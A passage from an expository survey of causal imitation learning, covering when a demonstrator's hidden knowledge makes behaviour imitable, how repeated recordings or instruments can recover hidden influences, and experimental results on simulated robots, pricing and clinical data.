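| Not imitable | Reports "not imitable" | Reports "not imitable" | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Errors of about 0.05% are sampling noise. Only the sequential criterion gave the right answer for all four diagrams. Using every recorded input, which Kumor and colleagues describe as the most common approach, failed on three. A second simulation used an artificial causal model and data adapted from real highway traffic. There, the sequential criterion came close to the demonstrator's performance, unlike the two simpler ways of choosing inputs.

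But even the wrong choices did little harm on average. In the random models for the diagram that is not imitable, the average loss was about 0.2 per cent, although the errors varied widely between models and some losses were larger. The coin game halves the imitator's success rate because it was designed to make the imitator fail.

### What "not imitable" rules out

"Not imitable" means that no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues show that one can prove this by finding two models that fit the diagram and produce the same recordings, but for which no single policy matches the demonstrator in both. Finding a single model in which no policy matches the demonstrator is also enough. The real world may be a different model, in which some policy does match the demonstrator.

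The recorded frequencies can sometimes show that it is. Zhang and colleagues call an outcome practically imitable if one policy works in every model that fits both the diagram and the actual data. In their example, a hidden bit is 1 in 90% of runs. The action sets an intermediate result, which equals the action 90% of the time, and a run succeeds if this result differs from the hidden bit. The demonstrator knows the bit and chooses the opposite value 90% of the time, so the success rate is

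0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82.

An imitator that always chooses 0 also succeeds 82% of the time, because the hidden bit is nearly always 1. The diagram alone does not guarantee this, because the same diagram also fits the guessing game in which only the demonstrator can see how a coin landed.

This calculation uses recordings of both the intermediate result and the outcome, but imitation data often lack the outcome. Another recorded variable can sometimes be used in its place. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of a company whose prices affect its profit only through its sales. An imitator that reproduces the distribution of sales then also reproduces the distribution of profit. Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulation where the intermediate result was an image of a handwritten digit. Their method came within 0.0634 of the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes, compared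 with 0.1900 for a clone that copied only how often the demonstrator took each action.

### Facts that matter only some of the time

An arrow in an ordinary diagram means that one variable can affect another, even if it does so only in some circumstances. Jamshidi and colleagues specify those circumstances using context-specific independence, which means that two variables are independent only when a third has a certain value. In their example, a driver adjusts to a speed limit that the recording leaves out. An imitator that doesn't know the limit can still match the driver's speed in heavy traffic, where speed doesn't depend on the limit, but not on an open road.

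To match the driver overall, the imitator must succeed in every context. Suppose we add to the original example an automatic system that takes over on open roads, so that nothing the driver does there affects the outcome. The whole task is then imitable, because the hidden limit doesn't affect the driver in heavy traffic, where the driver's actions still matter. An ordinary diagram would still contain arrows from the limit to the driver and from the driver to the outcome, so an analysis based on it would classify the task as not imitable.

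Jamshidi and colleagues prove that success in every context is always necessary, and that it is also sufficient if the variables that define the contexts have no causes in the diagram other than each other. In that case, the imitator learns a separate clone for each context and uses the one that applies.

With this extra detail, deciding whether a task is imitable becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. The number of contexts to check can grow exponentially. But on randomly generated diagrams, knowing context-specific facts about only three variables clearly increased the share of imitable tasks, even when the diagrams had hundreds of variables.

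In a simulated pricing problem that has no solution in the ordinary sense, the demonstrator earned an average reward of 1.367. A clone that copied the overall frequency of each action earned 1.194, and one that also used a recorded cause of the action earned 1.193. A method that combined context-specific facts with the recorded frequencies earned 1.358.

### From a few actions to a thousand

All these examples have one or two actions. In a task with 2,000 steps, the exact calculation takes about four hours, and the number of inputs grows at every step. Tagor and colleagues therefore solve the problem exactly for a short version of the task and reuse that pattern of inputs as a sliding window, so the imitator receives only the last k steps. In their experiments, k was 10 for one robot and 2 for another, and the calculation took seconds.

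Tagor and colleagues prove that the shortcut is valid under two assumptions: the causal structure must be the same at every step, and no relevant influence may reach back more than k steps. Their March 2026 version assumed only that each arrow spans at most k steps, which is not enough. The July version gives a counterexample in which every arrow spans a single step, but a chain of hidden causes links the outcome to an action two steps back, which a one-step window would miss.

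Tests of the method used simulated robots in mazes. In the first set of tasks, a four-legged robot walks in a hidden wind. The demonstrator, a trained program, knows which way its body is facing, while the imitator has only a compass in place of that information. The facing direction and the wind both affect the compass reading, so conditioning on the reading opens a path between them. In the second set, a humanoid robot walks through hidden ground tremors, and the imitator has a vibration sensor in place of the robot's velocity. The causal methods ignore the compass and the vibration sensor, which the ordinary methods use.

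Choosing the right inputs was not enough on long tasks, because small errors compounded as they do in ordinary cloning. Behavioural cloning with the causal inputs reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate for the four-legged robot in the medium maze, where a successful run took about 300 steps. The figure fell to 71.2% in the large maze, at about 700 steps, and to 30.8% for the humanoid in the medium maze, at over 1,000 steps.

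Two new methods deal with this by letting the imitator practise in the simulator. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each step in the demonstrations and 0 for each of the imitator's own steps, then learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. Causal IQ-Learn infers a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Both use only the causal inputs. The table shows how often each method reached the goal.

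| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, causal inputs | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Across the four tasks combined, the new methods achieved about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate, compared with 74% for cloning with the causal inputs. The last row is not very informative because the demonstrator nearly always failed.

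The zeros for ordinary cloning come from tests in which the hidden wind behaved differently than it had in training. For the three methods that practised in the simulator, the versions with the compass did about as well as those without it before the wind changed, and sometimes better. The collapse came only after the change. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the wrong inputs make an imitator fragile when hidden conditions change, and that tests under the original conditions may not reveal this fragility. The results also depended on how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. When the disturbance was only 15% of its full strength, ordinary cloning succeeded in 47.7% of runs in the medium maze and ordinary SQIL in 80.2%.

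A worked example by Tagor and colleagues shows the same effect in exact numbers. At a junction, a sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed route succeeds only when there is no wind. In the recordings, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good, and the demonstrator takes whichever one it is facing. A clone without the compass succeeds 75.0% of the time, like the demonstrator, and a clone with the compass succeeds 72.1% of the time. If the wind then blows three quarters of the time, the demonstrator and the clone without the compass both fall to 58.3%, and the clone with the compass falls to 51.7%. Giving some recorded situations more weight in training cannot correct this, because the misleading link between compass and action is present in all of them.

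The maze tasks do not fully meet the criterion, since the imitator never learns which way the robot is facing. Success there is evidence that the causal inputs are useful even without a guarantee, but it doesn't test the theorem. In some cases the imitators also beat the demonstrator. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which the criterion does hold. There, causal cloning matched the demonstrator, and a method that also used knowledge of the reward's form did better.

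### Drawing a diagram of a human mind

Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram means claiming that one thing does not directly affect another. The programmer of a simulated maze knows which arrows to leave out, but a diagram for a human demonstrator has to cover everything the person might have noticed, remembered or intended that could also affect the outcome. Kumor and colleagues consider the need for a diagram unavoidable, since an agent that faces hidden variables must get extra knowledge from somewhere. Tagor and colleagues warn that leaving out an arrow from a hidden cause to the action can lead to the wrong inputs and a biased policy.

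In *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning*, Ruan and Di (2022) drew such a diagram for highway drivers. Its hidden variables include the driver's skill, the lights of nearby cars, the actions of other drivers and how slippery the road is. They conclude that an imitator can match the driver by using the current and previous traffic situations and the previous action.

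The conclusion depends on which causal links the diagram leaves out. The diagram assumes that the driver's skill affects the world only through the driver's actions, which is plausible. It also assumes that the road's slipperiness at each step is independent of its slipperiness at other steps, but a real road that is icy now will probably be icy a second later. If the ice lasted, older situations and actions could also carry information about it, and the proof would no longer apply. Ruan and Di report that their method outperformed methods that ignore causes, including on real highway data. But those data don't contain the drivers' true reward, so nobody can check whether the imitator matched it.

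Recordings can rule out some diagrams, for example when two variables that should be independent turn out to be related, but they cannot settle the most important cases. Suppose people at a fork go left half the time, and the recording ends before anyone arrives. The recorded frequencies are the same whether people choose on a whim or because they know which road is open. The diagrams for these two cases differ only by an arrow from the hidden state to the outcome.

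A cautious analyst would include that arrow whenever a person might have known something relevant. Most recordings of human behaviour would then be "not imitable" unless the rest of the recording revealed what the person knew. In long tasks, plans and memories can also last much longer than any convenient window. Tagor and colleagues list persistent hidden goals and other agents' intentions among the cases in which their sliding window fails.

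## Can long or repeated recordings reveal the human's hidden state?

A recording can rule out more explanations if it shows the same person choosing several times. Suppose that in one population, half the people always go left at a fork and half always go right. In another, everyone flips a coin each time they arrive. If we record only one choice per person, the two populations look identical, because half of all choices are left in both. Recording two choices per person lets us tell them apart, because "left, left" has probability 1/2 in the first population and ½ · ½ = 1/4 in the second. This works only if the data show which choices came from the same person, since removing the names and shuffling the records would make the populations look identical again.

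Two choices per person are not always enough to identify the hidden groups. For example, in one population, half the people go left 70% of the time and the other half 30%. In a second population, 80% of people go left 60% of the time and the rest 10%. Both populations go left half the time overall, and in both the probability that a person goes left twice in a row is 29%. Describing two groups takes three numbers (the size of one group and each group's chance of going left), but two choices per person provide only two. A third choice distinguishes the populations, but only slightly, since the probability of going left three times in a row is 18.5% in the first and 17.3% in the second.

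Repeated choices show that something about a person persists, but not whether it is a habit or knowledge of the roads. To learn which, an analyst also needs to see what happens after each choice.

### A theorem for endless recordings

Vuorio and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, infinitely many recordings of infinite length are enough on their own to identify the interventional policy, which learns about the hidden state only from the effects of actions. The hidden state u must stay the same throughout each recording. The demonstrator's action may depend only on u and the current situation s, and what happens next may depend only on u, s and the action. The recordings must also be recurrent, meaning every combination of situation and action comes up infinitely often in each one.

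The proof relies on u never changing within a single recording i. The analyst can therefore find the demonstrator's policy, π_i(a | s), by counting how often each action followed each situation. Counting how often each new situation followed each action in each situation gives the behaviour of the world, P_i(s′ | s, a). The analyst then knows all of u's effects, though not what u is.

The imitator then treats the recordings as a list of worlds it might be in. After some steps of its own, it gives recording i the weight

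w_i ∝ Π_{j<t} P_i(s_{j+1} | s_j, a_j)

and chooses its next action from the weighted average Σ_i w_i · π_i(a_t | s_t). As the interventional policy requires, the weights ignore how likely the demonstrator was to take those steps. Nobody has to supply the starting probabilities of the hidden states, because each state turns up among the recordings as often as it does in life.

In the slot machine example, arm 1 is the right arm in a fifth of the recordings, and long recordings show how often it succeeds when it is right and when it is not. If the imitator pulls arm 1 and fails, the recordings in which arm 1 is right get a combined weight of 1/13. This matches the interventional policy's figure and is calculated from demonstrations alone. The calculation depends on the demonstrator sometimes pulling the wrong arm. If the demonstrator always pulled the right one, recordings in which arm 2 was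 right would contain no pulls of arm 1, so they could not show how often arm 1 succeeds when arm 2 is right.

### How people break the assumptions

Recurrence fails for most human demonstrations because skilled people rarely make every possible mistake even once, let alone infinitely often. It also fails when an action is irreversible, since a cook who has boiled an egg can't return it to its raw state and try again.

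Memory violates the other assumptions. Suppose that the person who presses a button three times and then stops repeats this cycle in one endless recording, with every camera frame the same. The number of presses the person remembers changes at every step, and the method averages over it, so the result is the memoryless clone again. Treating the last three actions as part of the situation would solve this case. But if the analyst treats the whole history as the situation, to allow for any kind of memory, no situation occurs twice, and the analyst cannot count how often each action follows a given situation.

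Changing intentions and changing conditions cause the same problem. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed hidden state may be a poor assumption for driving, because a hidden factor can apply to only one short stretch of a trip.

The interventional policy is also the wrong target for a private state, because the weights it gives to the possible states never change. If the imitator learns this policy from the people who always go left or always go right, and both roads are equally good, it goes left with probability one half at each visit, like the coin-flippers. It would do better to pick one recording at random at the start and follow that person's habits throughout.

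Vuorio and colleagues outline a method that works with finite data and uses only demonstrations. One network infers the hidden state from a complete demonstration, including the actions, while others learn how the world and the demonstrator behave in each inferred state. The learned model of the world then generates artificial runs in which the actions carry no information about the hidden state, and a further network learns from these runs to infer the state from the effects of actions alone. The method assumes that how the world behaves determines how the demonstrator behaves, so two people who act differently must face different worlds. This assumption fails when someone acts on a whim. The researchers expect the learning problem to be harder than in their main method, which lets the imitator practise in the real environment.

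### Fixed types of people

Economists often have the opposite kind of data, with only a few choices per person but many people. They want to recover the rules behind decisions such as changing jobs or replacing a machine, and they know that people differ in ways the data don't record.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, assume that the population contains a limited number of hidden types and that nobody changes type. They don't assume a particular formula for how each type chooses, which is what "nonparametric" means. In a simple case, the type is a private state, meaning that it affects people's choices but not how their recorded circumstances change afterwards. Three periods of data per person are then enough to identify the model if the recorded circumstances take at least as many different values as there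 are types, and if changes in them affect the types' choices in sufficiently different ways.

Suppose the circumstance is the weather and the types are cautious and bold drivers. Comparing each person's driving on wet and dry days does little to identify their type if rain slows both types equally, but it helps much more if rain slows only the cautious drivers.

This becomes harder if one choice directly influences the next, which economists call state dependence. Suppose half of people go left 90% of the time and the other half go right 90% of the time. A person's first two choices then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. They would match equally often if everyone were alike, flipping a coin for the first choice and then repeating their previous choice 82% of the time. Two choices per person can't distinguish these explanations, but a third can. After "left, right", the next choice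 is left 50% of the time if there are two groups, and 18% of the time if everyone tends to repeat their previous choice.

Real people may have both types and habits. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that identification is still possible with at least six periods if the same rules apply in every period (the process is stationary) and only the most recent period directly influences the next (it is first-order Markov).

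The types' choices also have to vary enough. If the two groups never deviate from their side, and the creatures of habit never deviate from their first choice, both populations produce only unbroken runs, half of them left and half right, and recording more periods can't tell them apart. Forcing everybody to go left once would distinguish them, because the people with fixed preferences would then return to their own side, while the creatures of habit would keep going left. An imitator's mistake acts like a forced move, so what it should do next depends on which explanation is correct.

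### Hidden states that change

Beliefs, plans and moods change, so fixed types describe them poorly. *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables* (Hu and Shum, 2008) allows the hidden state to vary from period to period and to depend on its own past and on earlier choices and circumstances. One of its examples is a worker's belief about how well an occupation suits them, which builds up with experience, like a memory.

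They prove that five consecutive periods of data on many people determine how people choose in each hidden state, and how the state and the recorded circumstances develop. If the rules are the same in every period, four are sufficient. The main conditions are:

- The process is first-order Markov, so the hidden state and the latest record together contain everything from the past that still matters.
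- The previous hidden state affects the present record only through the present hidden state and the previous record.
- Different hidden states leave sufficiently different traces in the records before and after. If there are only a few states, this means that certain tables of probabilities have an inverse.
- The link between one record and the next differs in strength from one hidden state to another.
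- Some known summary of the next record, such as its median, always rises with the hidden state, which puts the states in order.

The argument is easiest to follow if the hidden state has J possible values and the analyst sorts the records into J categories. Fix the present record w and the previous record w′. Let M(w, w′) be the table that gives the probability of w together with each possible next record, for each possible record from two periods ago. The data supply this table directly, and the assumptions split it into three:

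M(w, w′) = F(w) · D(w, w′) · G(w′).

F(w) gives the chance of each next record in each hidden state. The diagonal matrix D(w, w′) gives the chance of the present record in each hidden state. G(w′) gives the chance of each hidden state after each older record. None of the three is observable, but F doesn't depend on w′ and G doesn't depend on w.

Now take a second present record, v, and keep w′ the same. Multiplying M(w, w′) by the inverse of M(v, w′) cancels G. Repeating this with a different previous record gives a second product, and multiplying the first product by the inverse of the second cancels F(v). What remains is

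F(w) · Λ · F(w)⁻¹,

where Λ is again zero off the diagonal. Everything that went into this calculation came from the data. Linear algebra allows only one way to split the result into these factors if the entries of Λ are all different, apart from the order of the states. The columns of F(w) therefore show how people in each hidden state go on to behave, although nobody recorded the state. The remaining steps recover how the states change, and without stationarity these need the fifth period.

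The mathematics recovers the effects of hidden states without identifying what the states are. For example, it can show that people in one state brake more often and tend to stay in that state, but not whether the state is tiredness, caution or the effect of something they heard on the radio.

### A bus manager's hidden reasons

Hu and Shum check whether their conditions hold in a well-known economic model of Harold Zurcher, a bus depot manager who decided when to replace engines. The data contain his decisions and each bus's mileage since its last new engine. The hidden state could be his health, the weather or the condition of the roads.

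In one version of the model, the hidden state affects only how much he wants to keep the old engine. After a replacement, the mileage restarts from zero and grows in the same way whatever the hidden state was, so later mileage provides no information about the hidden state and the conditions fail. In the other version, the hidden state affects how far the bus travels, so the mileage does provide information about it and the conditions hold.

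Here, the private state in the first version is harder to identify than the world-linked state in the second. This is less of a problem for imitation than for economics, because an imitator with the full recorded history can reproduce the effects of a private state without identifying it. Identification may also be possible even when the conditions fail. But Hu and Shum warn that if the hidden state varies continuously while all the records are categorical, the data may fit several explanations. An example is someone's exact degree of tiredness, seen only through yes-or-no decisions.

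Their theorem also covers only one hidden number, and they leave the case of several to future work. A driver has several hidden states at once, such as a destination, a mood, a memory of the last junction and a guess about the car behind.

Even when the conditions hold, estimating the model can take a great deal of data. In slides on the same work, Hu and Shum report a simulation in which the record and the hidden state each have two possible values. They simulated 50,000 people 200 times and estimated the model with and without access to the hidden state. The average estimates were close. But for one probability of about 0.05, the standard error was 0.0019 with the hidden state and 0.0754 without it, which is larger than the probability itself. Standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting this fortyfold increase would take about 1,600 times as much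 data. Most of the other standard errors were 10 to 20 times larger without the hidden state.

### Mice and people who change strategy

Neuroscientists fit models with changing hidden states to real choices. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied mice that had to judge what they saw, and also analysed human data. They used a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state switches at random between a few values and each value has its own rule for choosing. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) explains that each rule is a set of weights for what the animal senses and for other influences, such as its recent choices and rewards.

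The mice had one "engaged" state, in which they relied heavily on what they saw, and several biased states, in which they often made mistakes. A state typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials, and the mice often switched several times in a session. The states were similar across mice. This model attributes many of the mistakes to long stretches of a different strategy, whereas researchers had often treated them as isolated lapses that could happen on any trial. A clone that averaged over the states would be slightly inattentive all the time, instead of attentive for long periods and then careless like the mouse.

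People show similar runs. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* (Weilnhammer, Stuke and colleagues, 2023) combined 66 studies in which 4,317 people made 21.05 million judgements between two options. Their answers matched the stimulus 73.5% of the time, and a correct answer made further correct answers more likely for about three trials. People repeated their previous answer in 56.0% of wrong answers and 51.8% of correct ones. The researchers conclude that people alternate between relying on their senses and on what they have recently perceived. People were also more confident when either influence was strong, so confidence ratings would not reveal which one they were relying on.

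Ashwood and colleagues model the hidden state as jumping between a few strategies, while Weilnhammer and colleagues model it as two influences that rise and fall in slow, opposite waves. Both models can account for stretches of good and bad performance. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their model with versions that lacked the waves or the build-up of evidence over time. This comparison can show that those parts improve the model, but not that a model with sudden jumps would do worse.

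More than one model can predict a person's choices well. Testing on new trials ranks only the models that researchers have fitted. A proof of uniqueness rules out every other model that satisfies the same assumptions, including models nobody has tried, but it doesn't apply if the assumptions are wrong. Some of the findings also follow from how the models are set up. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) uses a hidden Markov model to label people's choices as exploring or exploiting. The model's rules, fixed in advance, are that people are equally likely to pick any option while exploring and always pick the same option while exploiting. Fitting it to the data can estimate when people switch between these two states, but can't reveal a third.

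Measuring more than a subject's choices can help show whether a state inferred from those choices is real. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, mice judged sounds or images while standing on a running wheel, with pauses between trials long enough for them to become drowsy. The researchers chose the number of hidden states by testing how well each version of the model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. Accurate predictions alone would show only that the model was useful, but the states also tracked the animals' arousal and movements. This is better evidence that the states correspond to something real in the mice, though such measurements would not reveal a memory or an intention that had no effect on the body.

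## What can be recovered when graphs and long recordings are not enough?

When a causal diagram rules out a guaranteed match and the recordings are too short to reveal anyone's hidden state, an analyst can still make progress by assuming how the hidden influence works, for example that it adds to each action or that it fades after a few steps. Such assumptions suit disturbances that neither the human nor the recording captures, such as wind. If no such assumption is believable, the data may still provide bounds on how well an imitator can do.

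### A headwind and a throttle

Suppose a pilot has to keep a drone level with a moving target. The drone is s metres behind, and the pilot gives two units of throttle for each metre. A headwind pushes the drone back by u metres, and an automatic stabiliser adds u units of throttle to resist it. The log contains only the total throttle, a. The rest of the lag, z, dates from before the wind got up. In this invented example,

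s = z + u and a = 2s + u,

where z and u are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Negative values mean that the drone is ahead or has a tailwind.

An imitator should learn the pilot's rule, which has a slope of 2. Ordinary regression of the throttle on the lag gives

Cov(s, a) / Var(s) = (2 · 2 + 1) / 2 = 2.5.

When the drone is 2 metres behind, the wind accounts for 1 metre of that on average. The log therefore shows an average of 5 units, 4 from the pilot and 1 from the stabiliser. A clone would give all 5 itself, and the stabiliser would then add its own share again. More data would not correct this, because the logged average would still be 2.5 units per metre.

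The older part of the lag solves the problem because it has nothing to do with the wind. If z is one metre larger, the lag is one metre larger on average and the throttle two units higher, so

Cov(z, a) / Cov(z, s) = 2 / 1 = 2.

A variable used in this way is called an instrument. It must be independent of the hidden disturbance, affect the action only through the situation, and have a real effect on the situation. If z had only a tenth of its effect on the lag, it would be a weak instrument. The ratio would still be 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, but dividing by 0.1 would magnify any sampling error tenfold.

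The method also assumes that the wind's effect adds to the pilot's. A causal diagram doesn't show how effects combine, which is why an instrument can give an exact answer where the graphical criteria give none.

### Using the past as an instrument

Recordings rarely separate the old part of a situation from the new. Swamy and colleagues, in their work on persistent noise, use the previous situation instead. In their model, each gust disturbs two successive actions:

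a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}.

The gust u_{t−1} also disturbed the previous action, which helped to produce the present situation s_t. This makes s_t misleading. But the previous situation, s_{t−1}, came before that gust. It is independent of both disturbances in a_t, and it still influences s_t, so it meets the conditions for an instrument. The policy to look for is one whose errors average zero whatever the previous situation was:

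E[a_t − π(s_t) | s_{t−1}] = 0.

Swamy and colleagues offer two ways to find it. ResiduIL uses only the recordings. It trains a second network to predict the policy's error from s_{t−1}, and adjusts the policy until the network can no longer predict the error. DoubIL also needs a simulator. It first trains an ordinary clone, then starts the simulator from each recorded s_{t−1} and runs the clone for one step. The resulting situation contains a new gust instead of the one that disturbed the recorded action. DoubIL then trains a second policy so that its average action over several such situations matches the recorded action.

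The averaging is essential. In the throttle example, fitting the recorded throttle to individual simulated lags would give a slope of 1, because half the variation in those lags comes from new gusts that didn't affect the recording. The paper's outline of DoubIL shows this simpler fit, but the experiments used averages.

Both methods beat cloning in simulations of a moon lander and two running robots. With enough data, they nearly matched the demonstrator on the two robots. Comparing a clone with a corrected policy also shows where the disturbance is strongest. In the throttle example, the difference is 2.5s − 2s = s/2, which is the average headwind when the drone is s metres behind.

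### Noise and knowledge together

Human demonstrators usually also know things that the recording leaves out. Shao and colleagues therefore combine the two problems:

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^ε.

Here u_t^o is what only the demonstrator knows, and u_t^ε is noise that nobody observes, with an average of zero. Both can change during a run, and both can affect what happens next. The imitator cannot recover π_E itself, so the target is its average given the recorded history:

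π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, u_t^o) | h_t].

Cloning does not find this average. It learns

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[u_t^ε | h_t],

and the last term isn't zero, because lasting noise leaves traces in the history.

The solution is to assume that the noise fades within k steps, so the present noise is unrelated to anything in the history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}. Averaging both sides over the ways that older history could have continued gives

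E[a_t | h_{t−k}] = E[π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] + E[u_t^ε | h_{t−k}].

The last term is now zero, which leaves the moment condition

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

The older history is the instrument, and the recording supplies everything in the condition except the policy. Shao and colleagues state their assumption as independence between the noise at step t and the noise at step t − k. The derivation also requires the noise at step t to be independent of all noise before step t − k. A disturbance that returns every day or every week would violate this requirement.

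The DML-IL algorithm trains one network to generate possible continuations of each older history and another to choose actions based on the generated histories. These histories do not contain the particular noise that disturbed the recorded action.

Even a perfect solution to the condition would have two problems. First, it gives the average action, so if a person steers left round a post half the time and right the other half, the learned policy drives straight into the post. Second, it is still the conditional policy with only the noise removed, so correcting for noise such as wind does not prevent self-delusion.

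### What the bound says

Shao and colleagues limit the imitation gap, measured in total reward, by

T²(cεν + 2δ).

- T is the number of steps. It appears squared because there are T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect the reward at up to T steps.
- ε is the error left in the moment condition after training, meaning how far the policy's mistakes still follow a pattern in the older history.
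- ν, the ill-posedness, is the largest factor by which a policy's true error can exceed the error that the instrument reveals. A weak instrument makes it large.
- c measures how much a small change in the intended action changes the distribution of actual actions once the noise is added. For standard normal noise it is ½, and for quieter noise it is larger.
- δ limits how much the history leaves unknown about u_t^o. It counts twice because the proof uses it once for the demonstrator's actions and once for the imitator's.

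If the demonstrator knows nothing extra, δ is zero and the formula reduces to the bound that Swamy and colleagues proved.

The bound shows which quantities matter but is too loose to guarantee much. In a task with 500 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 500, so the bound is only informative if the expression in brackets is below 0.002. The history must also reveal u_t^o at every step, including the first, when there are no past actions to infer it from. The game with a prize in one of two boxes does not meet this condition.

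The definition of ν is also flawed. It divides a policy's distance from π_E by the policy's error in the moment condition. π_h satisfies this condition exactly, so its error is zero, but it still differs from π_E whenever the history leaves something unknown. In that case, ν is infinite if π_h is among the policies considered, and the bound gives no guarantee in the mixed case it was designed for. Measuring the distance from π_h instead would be a natural fix, but the proof would also have to change.

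### Ticket prices and running robots

The experiments give better evidence that the method works. In the simulated airline market, which has unrecorded demand and cost noise, each method learned from 40 runs of 500 steps. DML-IL outperformed ResiduIL, which corrects only for the noise, especially when the noise lasted a single step. Cloning did little better than random pricing with or without the history, so adding the history did not help while the noise remained.

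DML-IL's lead shrank as the noise lasted longer. When k was 20, it did about as well as ResiduIL, because a history that ended 20 steps ago contained little information about current demand.

The pattern was similar for Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper, the three simulated robots with a hidden target speed. DML-IL did best on all three, and its performance fell as k grew, most visibly for Ant and Half Cheetah. The researchers scaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that the history would contain a clue to it, which real recordings may lack. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since two other methods for solving the same moment condition failed on Ant.

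The user has to supply k, and Shao and colleagues name this as the main limitation because data generally cannot confirm the value. They tested wrong values of k in two tasks where the noise lasted 10 steps. In the scores below, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator without noise.

| k given to the method | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
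| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Setting k slightly too small did little harm to the robot's performance, but its score halved when k was lowered from 6 to 5. Erring toward a larger k keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. Nothing in the recording shows at which value of k the sudden drop occurs.

### Can the data reveal a bad instrument?

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to choose the instrument from the data. They first show that the choice matters. When each disturbance affected three successive actions instead of two, the previous situation was no longer a valid instrument, and both methods by Swamy and colleagues did much worse.

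The test uses a past situation as a candidate instrument to estimate a policy, then checks whether the leftover errors are independent of the candidate. They will be if the instrument is valid, because the errors are then pure noise. The search starts with the most recent situation and moves back until a candidate passes.

Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation, and the test depends on the difference. Suppose some of the older lag in the throttle example came from the same wind, so z = v + u, where v is independent of u and also has a variance of 1. The instrument is now invalid and gives a slope of 7/3 instead of 2. The leftover error is (u − v)/3, which has no correlation with z.

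If u and v are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the test can detect that the instrument is invalid. When z is 2 or −2, u and v are equal and the error is 0. When z is 0, they differ and the error is 2/3 or −2/3. The candidate therefore predicts the size of the error, though not its sign. But if u and v follow the normal distribution, their sum and difference are independent, and the invalid instrument passes the test.

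Zeng and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. In a linear system where all the noise is normally distributed, every candidate instrument passes the test, valid or not. If some of the noise is not normally distributed, only valid instruments pass, given unlimited data. For nonlinear systems they prove a similar result under a further technical assumption. In simulations with a moon lander and two running robots, the test eventually chose correctly more than 80% of the time for every type of noise they tried, and about 90% for the robots. With few recordings, the test may fail to detect an invalid candidate, and a search that starts with the most recent situation will then stop too early. The researchers also warn that the method may do worse if the pattern of disturbance changes over time.

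### Noisy measurements of what the human knew

Sometimes the recording contains a poor measurement of the hidden state. For example, a doctor at the bedside may judge how ill a patient is, while the data contain only vital signs and laboratory results. In *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Bo and Ghassami (2026) ask how to learn from such data when the measuring equipment or the mix of patients differs where the imitator is used.

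The target is the action that demonstrators would most often take if someone set the recorded situation from outside, without changing how common each hidden state is. Two imperfect clues to the hidden state, the noisy measurement and the previous recorded situation, can be enough to identify that action.

An invented example shows how. Half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to exactly those patients. A blood test is right 80% of the time. Among patients whose heart rate is high now, 60% are severely ill if it was normal an hour ago, and 90% if it was already high. In these two groups the test is positive in 56% and 74% of cases, and doctors treat 60% and 90%. An increase of 18 points in positive tests thus goes with an increase of 30 points in treatment. Among all patients, 50% of tests are positive, which is 6 points below the first group. Extending the line gives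 a treatment rate of

60% − 6 · (30/18)% = 50%.

This is how often doctors would treat if a high heart rate were not evidence of illness. The calculation never used the true severity. With more hidden states, the same step requires inverting a matrix. Each clue then needs at least as many distinguishable values as there are hidden states, and both clues must be informative enough for the inverse to exist.

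The example also shows that the target gives up useful evidence, since a high heart rate is some evidence of illness. A clone would treat all these patients, most of whom need the drug, while the corrected rule gives treatment a probability of 50%. Ignoring heart rate protects against a new blood test with different errors, or a changed link between heart rate and illness, but Bo and Ghassami accept that using the measurements usually helps when conditions stay the same.

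The researchers tested the method on intensive care records, with blood lactate as the hidden state. It predicted decisions better than cloning when the patients and the measurement errors changed. The vital signs were real, but the dataset doesn't record treatments, so the researchers generated the doctors' decisions from a rule that fits their model. The test therefore provides no evidence that real doctors decide this way.

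### When only bounds remain

Without an instrument or a second clue, many explanations may fit the same data and give different answers. In partial identification, we look for what is true under all of them, usually a range of possible answers instead of a single number.

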